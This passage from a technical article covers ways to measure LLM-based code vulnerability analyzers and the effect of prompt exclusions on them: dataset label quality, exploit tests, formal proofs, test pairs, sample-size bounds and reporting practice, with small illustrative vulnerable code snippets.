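In an example with 100 snippets, two reviewers agree on 90, and each labels 20 percent as vulnerable. If they assigned labels at random with these frequencies, both would choose "vulnerable" 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "safe" 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68 percent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. If each reviewer labeled half the snippets vulnerable, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.80. Because the same number of disagreements can give different values of kappa, researchers should also publish the counts for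 all four combinations of the two reviewers' labels.

Firouzi and Ghafari report a kappa of 0.94. They don't make clear whether they calculated it before or after the reviewers discussed their disagreements, and only a kappa calculated before the discussion would measure independent agreement.

Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable from each of several public collections. In SVEN, whose creators had labeled the functions by hand, 94 percent of these labels were correct. In CodeXGLUE, only 24 percent were, although people had judged whether each commit (a saved set of changes to a program) was related to security. Many of these judgments were wrong, and every function changed in a commit judged security-related was labeled vulnerable.

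### Functions paired with their patches

Collections such as BigVul apply the same rule automatically. They start from commits that repaired a known flaw and label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. But a repair often changes harmless functions too, for example to report more errors or to call the repaired function differently. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier check in which only 25 percent of BigVul's vulnerable labels were correct, compared with 60 percent in DiverseVul, the best of the four collections checked. BigVul was the main source of training examples for VC-Judge.

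For their own collection, PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues used stricter rules. They label a function as vulnerable if one of these conditions holds:

- It is the only function that the repair changed.
- The public description of the flaw mentions the function by name.
- The description mentions the file, and the repair changed only this function in that file.

In a manual check of PrimeVul's labels, 86 percent of those from the first rule were correct, as were 92 percent of those from the two rules based on descriptions. If each figure comes from 50 functions, as in the other checks, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 74 to 93 percent and 81 to 97 percent. Because of the wrong labels, a perfect analyzer would appear to miss roughly 8 to 14 percent of the functions labeled vulnerable. Showing that an exclusion hides fewer than 5 percent of flaws therefore requires rechecking the labels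 first. The manual check covered only the "vulnerable" labels. Patched functions are labeled safe, but they may contain other flaws that nobody has reported.

Each of PrimeVul's 5,480 pairs contains a vulnerable function and its patched version, which share at least 80 percent of their text. An analyzer that reacts only to dangerous-looking code will give both versions the same verdict. Ding and colleagues therefore score each pair as a whole, recording whether the analyzer judges both functions correctly, calls both vulnerable, calls both safe, or judges both incorrectly.

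A model can have this weakness and still score high on ordinary accuracy. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 was 97 percent accurate, mainly because safe functions outnumbered vulnerable ones by about 36 to 1 in the test set. But it judged both functions correctly in only 2.3 percent of the pairs and called both safe in 88 percent. Today's models are far stronger, but the same problem can arise whenever vulnerable code is rare.

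Researchers still use these pairs, and *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compares several detection systems on them. But newer models may have been trained on the functions, the patches and the published descriptions. Ding and colleagues divided PrimeVul by commit date so that a model trained on the older part couldn't learn from later repairs. This split doesn't help with a general-purpose model whose training data extend past 2024.

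### Flaws inserted on purpose

Researchers can avoid testing on publicly known flaws by inserting new ones into existing code. In *AVIATOR*, Lbath, Amini and colleagues (2025) describe a system of 13 components, many of them language-model agents. Some agents study a function, choose a place for a flaw of a given type and insert it. Other components then compare the new version with the original, run a static analyzer and correct the result. Each vulnerable version is paired with its original, and the type of flaw is known in advance.

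The researchers tested the system on three sets of C and C++ code. For two of them, they used ESBMC, a program that searches systematically for inputs that lead to an error. It confirmed the intended flaw in 95 percent of attempts on one set and 91 percent on the other, but the statistical tests list only 34 and 38 programs, with five attempts each. For the third set, three of the researchers examined 100 functions from PrimeVul. They reached a decision on 97 and found the flaw in 90 of those, or 93 percent. A simpler version with a single model succeeded in only 31 percent of attempts on the set where the full system reached 91 percent, so every result needs checking when one model is asked to "add a vulnerability".

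Lbath and colleagues note that the manual check can establish only a weakness, not a vulnerability, because the functions lack the surrounding program. An analyzer whose prompt requires an exploitable path could therefore be correct to pass code labeled vulnerable in the test. Inserted flaws are still especially useful for testing exclusions, because researchers can place them exactly where an exclusion might hide them.

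### Exploit tests

An exploit test runs the code and attacks it. For `find_user`, suppose the test database contains Alice and two other users:

```python
def test_lookup(db):
    assert len(find_user(db, "alice")) == 1

def test_attack(db):
    assert find_user(db, "x' OR 'a'='a") == []
```

The first test checks that the function works, and the second fails if the attack returns any users.

| Version of `find_user` | Lookup test | Attack test |
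|---|---|---|
| Original | passes | fails |
| Parameterized query | passes | passes |
| Always returns an empty list | fails | passes |
| Original, but rejects names containing ` OR ` | passes | passes |

Without the lookup test, a function that does nothing would count as secure. The last version passes both tests but is still vulnerable because SQL also accepts `or` in lowercase, so a failed attack shows only that the code resists that particular attack.

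The output alone may not reveal an attack. *DualGauge* (2025) describes a secure and a vulnerable program that both return nothing and report no error. The vulnerable one opens a forbidden file before it fails, while the secure one rejects the path without opening the file. To tell them apart, a test has to observe whether the program opened the file.

Several current benchmarks run such attacks on generated code. In CWEval, the generator completes a single function. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 32 models, with 380,800 programs in total. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had models write the server side of complete web applications. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) built CASE-Bench by removing the vulnerable part of real projects and having models write it again. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge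 and colleagues, 2026) did the same with functions, whole files and larger parts of a project.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 119 in five languages | 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of programs from the newest main models worked but failed the attack test | Santos de Moura and colleagues |
| BaxBench | 392 | On average, attacks succeeded against more than half of the working programs | Vero and colleagues |
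| CASE-Bench | 145 from 51 projects | One insecure example in the context raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 points | Yu and colleagues |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | 450 from 150 flaws | The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of tasks | Wu and colleagues |

The researchers chose tasks where a security mistake is likely, so these percentages don't measure how often models write insecure code in ordinary work. Wu and colleagues also favored flaws whose fixes spanned many lines and files.

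The tests themselves need testing. Yu and colleagues ran theirs on four versions of each task:

- the vulnerable version, which had to work and fall to the attack
- the patched version, which had to work and resist it
- another secure version, written by a reviewer who had not seen the patch
- a version that refuses every request, which had to fail the functional tests

The other secure version passed in 143 of 145 tasks. In six tasks, the version that refuses everything passed the functional tests until the researchers strengthened them. Manual attacks agreed with the tests' verdicts in 95.7 percent of the audited cases, so even carefully checked exploit tests can be wrong in about one case in 23. For 40 of the tasks, the researchers also wrote three variants of the attack to catch code that blocks only one form of it.

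Wu and colleagues started from another collection of tests and found that many of them examined the source text instead of running an attack, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comments. They rewrote the tests and required that the vulnerable code still fail the security test after they pasted lines from the patch into it as comments.

*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write the attacks and refines each one until it distinguishes secure from insecure solutions. This saves expert time, but a model that doesn't recognize a type of flaw can't write an attack for it, and an analyzer built on the same model may well miss it too.

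Researchers can test an analyzer on programs that an exploit test has already attacked. The programs that were successfully exploited are reliable vulnerable cases for measuring recall. Programs that survived are less reliable as safe cases, because a finding that looks like a false alarm may be a real flaw that the attack didn't cover.

### Formal proof in *Broken by Default*

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used a solver called Z3 to prove that generated code was vulnerable. A solver receives a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. One of their examples is a line of C that reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each:

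```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

A 32-bit number can't exceed 2³² − 1, and larger results start again from zero. The researchers had Z3 search for an `n` for which the 32-bit result of `n` times four is smaller than `n`. One answer is 2³⁰ + 1. Multiplying it by four gives 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4, so the program reserves four bytes and then tries to store about a billion numbers in them.

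The proof covers only the formula, which may not match the program. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, C does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, and the same `n` causes no overflow. The proof also doesn't establish that an attacker can choose `n`, or that no other part of the program rejects large values. The researchers' tool, COBALT, finds suspicious lines by matching patterns before it gives a formula to Z3, so it can miss a check elsewhere.

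COBALT flagged 55.8 percent of 3,500 programs that seven models wrote in response to 500 requests. Z3 produced a proof for 1,055 of the flagged programs, a little over half, and COBALT flagged the rest by pattern matching alone. The researchers then selected seven findings and tried to exploit them. Six attempts succeeded, four by causing memory errors. The seventh failed because the Python version they used blocked the attack.

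In a separate experiment, Blain and Noiseux tested whether models recognize flaws in their own code. They returned 89 programs with proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the programs as vulnerable, or 79 percent (95 percent interval, 69 to 86 percent).

| Model | First released | Programs reviewed | Identified as vulnerable |
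|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | version not stated | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 17 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 18 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | October 2024 | 19 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 18 | 12 |

These models were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The 89 programs come from an earlier set of 50 requests, not the 500 behind the main result. The researchers contrast the 79 percent with 55.8 percent, but the matching rate for the earlier set is 64.8 percent.

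The experiment measures only recall because all the programs counted as vulnerable. A model that called every program vulnerable would have identified all 89, as Mistral Large did with its 17. The paper doesn't say whether a review had to name the proven flaw, so a model could have received credit for reporting something else. The result suggests that models can recognize many of the flaws they write, but an analyzer with the same recall could be useless if it flagged most safe code too. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind COBALT and have an interest in showing that generated code needs formal checking.

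### Static analyzers as a reference

Researchers often use static analyzers as ground truth because they take few resources to run. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine studies of generated code from leading 2025 venues and found that eight used static analysis to evaluate the code. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, argues that passing an exploit test is a property of the code, unlike a static label, which is a property of the checker.

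The errors can be large. In a study of GitHub Copilot code cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18 percent of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74 percent. If researchers used CodeQL's results from Firouzi and Ghafari's study as ground truth, a perfect analyzer would appear to have only 67 percent recall, because it would rightly reject a third of CodeQL's findings, and only 34 percent precision, because CodeQL missed most of the real flaws.

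Requiring two tools to agree helps only a little. When CodeQL and Semgrep both flagged a program, they were right 76 percent of the time, but together they found only 30 percent of the vulnerable programs. A static analyzer is therefore better for finding code that an expert should review than for deciding whether the language model was right.

### A test with and without the exclusions

A test of exclusions needs both ordinary code and cases written to challenge each exclusion:

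1. Have experts label the code before they see any verdict.
2. Run the analyzer on the same code with and without the exclusions.
3. List every verdict and finding that changed.
4. Have experts judge the changed cases.
5. Write test pairs for each exclusion, with one harmless and one harmful version.
6. Add flaws that are close to the excluded pattern.
7. Repeat the test on a held-out set that nobody used while writing the exclusions.

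Experts should label the code before they see the analyzer's explanations, so that the explanations don't influence them. The labeling rules should be ready before they start, including whether a placeholder password in a demonstration counts as a flaw.

Everything except the exclusions must stay the same between the two runs, including the model version and the rule for the verdict. If the team uses a separate call to check precedents, the test should include that call too. The team should also do each run several times.

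Suppose a team tests 100 vulnerable and 100 safe snippets and takes the majority verdict of five runs for each prompt.

| | Flagged both times | Only without exclusions | Only with exclusions | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 78 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Safe | 6 | 21 | 3 | 70 |

The exclusions lower recall from 90 to 80 percent and the false positive rate from 27 to 9 percent. The snippets flagged only with exclusions probably reflect random variation, because an exclusion shouldn't create findings. To test whether the lost flaws could also be due to chance, the team can use the exact form of McNemar's test, which compares the 12 flaws found only without exclusions with the 2 found only with them. If the exclusions had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3 percent of the time.

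The team knows about the 8 vulnerable snippets in the last column only because experts labeled the code first. Comparing the two runs would never have revealed them. The team also has to compare individual findings as well as verdicts, because if an analyzer reports command injection and a hard-coded password, an exclusion can remove the first finding while the verdict remains "vulnerable".

#### Judging the changed cases

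For each finding that disappeared, experts can decide whether the flaw is real and whether the exclusion covers it as written.

| | The exclusion covers it | The exclusion doesn't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real flaw** | The exclusion is too broad, or the team accepts this cost | The analyzer stretched the exclusion, or the change was chance |
| **False alarm** | The exclusion works as intended | A useful change, but not one to rely on |

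Narrowing an exclusion can recover the flaws in the first cell. If the analyzer applies an exclusion more broadly than it was written, adding an explicit exception may help, or the team can move the exclusion into a separate filter pass that records its decisions.

The experts shouldn't know which prompt produced a finding, and they should also re-examine some unchanged cases. If they re-examined only the changed ones, they would correct label errors only in those cases, which could make the exclusions look better or worse than they are.

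#### Test pairs and nearby flaws

A good test pair differs only in what makes the flaw real. For the exclusion "Do not report shell commands built from constants", the harmless version could be:

```python
FOLDERS = {"logs": "/var/log/shop", "images": "/srv/images"}

def folder_size(choice):
    folder = FOLDERS[choice]
    return subprocess.check_output("du -sh " + folder, shell=True, text=True)
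```

A visitor can choose only between two fixed folders. The harmful version changes one line:

```python
    folder = FOLDERS.get(choice, choice)
```

If the visitor's choice isn't in the table, the harmful version uses the visitor's own text as the folder name, so the visitor can add a command to it. The analyzer should flag this version and pass the harmless one. The team can score each pair of versions, much as Ding and colleagues do with PrimeVul, both with and without the exclusion.

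| Flagged without the exclusion | Flagged with the exclusion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | Harmful version only | Removes the false alarm and keeps the flaw |
| Both versions | Neither | Removes the false alarm and hides the flaw |
| Harmful version only | Neither | Hides a flaw without removing a false alarm |
| Harmful version only | Harmful version only | None |

If an exclusion covers a whole category, such as denial of service, an analyzer that follows its instructions will not flag the harmful version in a test pair. The policy caused that miss, so it should not be counted as a mistake by the analyzer.

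Test pairs check the boundary that the author had in mind. Flaws near the pattern can show whether the analyzer moves that boundary, or whether the author drew it in the wrong place. For the shell exclusion, a team could add these:

- a folder name from a settings page that staff can edit, which the analyzer might mistake for a constant
- a constant command that runs a script visitors can overwrite, which the exclusion covers although it is dangerous
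- a harmless constant command in a function that also lacks a necessary login check
- the original `find_user`, which also joins strings but has nothing to do with the shell

If the analyzer starts to miss `find_user`, the exclusions may have made it more reluctant to report flaws in general.

#### The held-out set

A team usually rewrites an exclusion until it passes the available tests, so the final result on those tests will overstate how well the exclusion works. Suppose a team writes ten drafts, each of which hides 10 percent of real flaws, and tries them on 20 flaws. Any one draft has a 12 percent chance of hiding none of the 20 (0.9²⁰). If the drafts' errors are independent, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one draft hides none. The team would probably choose that draft, although it is no better than the others.

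The held-out set gives a fair estimate only the first time it is used. If the team changes an exclusion after seeing the results, it needs new cases for the next estimate. The estimate can also be unfair if copies of the same code appear in both the development and held-out sets. Ding and colleagues found that up to 18.9 percent of the vulnerable test functions in older collections also appeared in the training data. In PrimeVul, they kept all functions from one commit in the same split, and a team should likewise keep both halves of a test pair in the same set.

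### How many cases the test needs

If an exclusion hides none of 60 known flaws, the team can be 95 percent confident that it hides no more than about 5 percent of the relevant flaws. With 20 known flaws, the bound is roughly 14 percent. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. An exclusion that hides a share *p* of the relevant flaws then has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of hiding none of *n* cases, and the 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. When the bound is small, it is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

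Even one hidden flaw makes a larger sample necessary. The table gives the exact number of cases required for each upper bound.

| Known flaws hidden | Bound of 10% | Bound of 5% | Bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Only real flaws that the analyzer reports without the exclusion count toward these numbers. CrowdStrike checked 85 answers, which is more than 60, but the safe answers among them can't be used to measure missed flaws. The bound also applies to only one exclusion at a time. Anthropic's `/security-review` prompt has 30 exclusions and precedents in its filtering rules, so testing each with 60 flaws would require 1,800. A team with less time could start with the exclusions that cover the most serious flaws.

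Sixty versions of the same function don't count as 60 independent cases, because the analyzer will probably treat them alike. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem, with six projects supplying 67 of their 145 tasks, so they grouped the results by project in their statistical analysis.

#### Oversampling and reweighting

A random sample usually contains too few of the cases an exclusion affects to test it. Suppose a generator wrote 10,000 snippets, 200 of which contain a shell call, and 60 of those 200 are vulnerable. A random sample of 500 would include about ten snippets with shell calls, about three of them vulnerable. The team can instead find all 200 with a text search, label every one, and take a random sample of the other code.

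| | Shell calls | Other code |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 200 | 9,800 |
| Labeled snippets | 200 | 490 |
| Snippets that each label represents | 1 | 20 |
| Vulnerable among the labeled | 60 | 100 |
| Vulnerable and flagged, with the exclusion | 42 | 90 |

Among the labeled snippets, the analyzer flags 132 of 160 vulnerable ones, for a recall of 82.5 percent. But shell calls make up 29 percent of the labeled set and only 2 percent of the generator's code. To correct for this, the team multiplies each count by the number of snippets that a label represents:

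(42 × 1 + 90 × 20) / (60 × 1 + 100 × 20) = 1,842 / 2,060 = 89.4 percent

This is the recall to use when correcting the generator's overall vulnerability rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It barely reflects the exclusion's effect on shell calls, where recall is only 70 percent, so the team needs both figures.

The text search must not depend on the analyzer's verdicts, or flaws that the analyzer always misses will never enter the sample. The search should also cover other ways of running a shell command, such as Python's `os.system`. Reweighting makes the estimate more sensitive to chance, because each missed flaw in the other code counts as 20.

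### What to report

A published result should include the full prompt, because a few words can change what the analyzer reports. Morkonda and colleagues print their prompt, which told GPT-4o to avoid assumptions and report only flaws detected "with high confidence." This is a form of minimum-confidence exclusion. GPT-4o supplied 436 of the study's 995 findings, but the researchers describe no run without the instruction, so its effect on those findings is unknown.

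The report should give the reason for each exclusion next to its wording, so that readers can judge whether a reason such as "another process handles outdated libraries" is true for their own company. For each filter outside the prompt, the report should give the rule and the number of findings it removed.

Recall by flaw type is necessary because an average can hide a large loss. Suppose a team tests an analyzer on 60 known flaws of each of four types:

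| Flaw type | Found without exclusions | Found with exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 54 (90%) | 36 (60%) |
| SQL injection | 57 (95%) | 57 (95%) |
| Path traversal | 51 (85%) | 50 (83%) |
| Hard-coded credentials | 54 (90%) | 49 (82%) |
| All types | 216 (90%) | 192 (80%) |

The exclusions lower overall recall by 10 points, and most of the loss is in command injection. A team whose programs never call a shell might accept that, but a hosting company probably shouldn't. The false positive rate with and without exclusions belongs beside this table because it shows what the team gained from them.

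Other researchers also need the exact model version, the number of runs, the rule for turning findings into verdicts, and how the team chose and labeled the code. A name such as "Mistral Large, latest" isn't enough, because the provider can replace the model behind it. If the team publishes its held-out cases, it should write new ones for later tests, since future models may train on the published ones.
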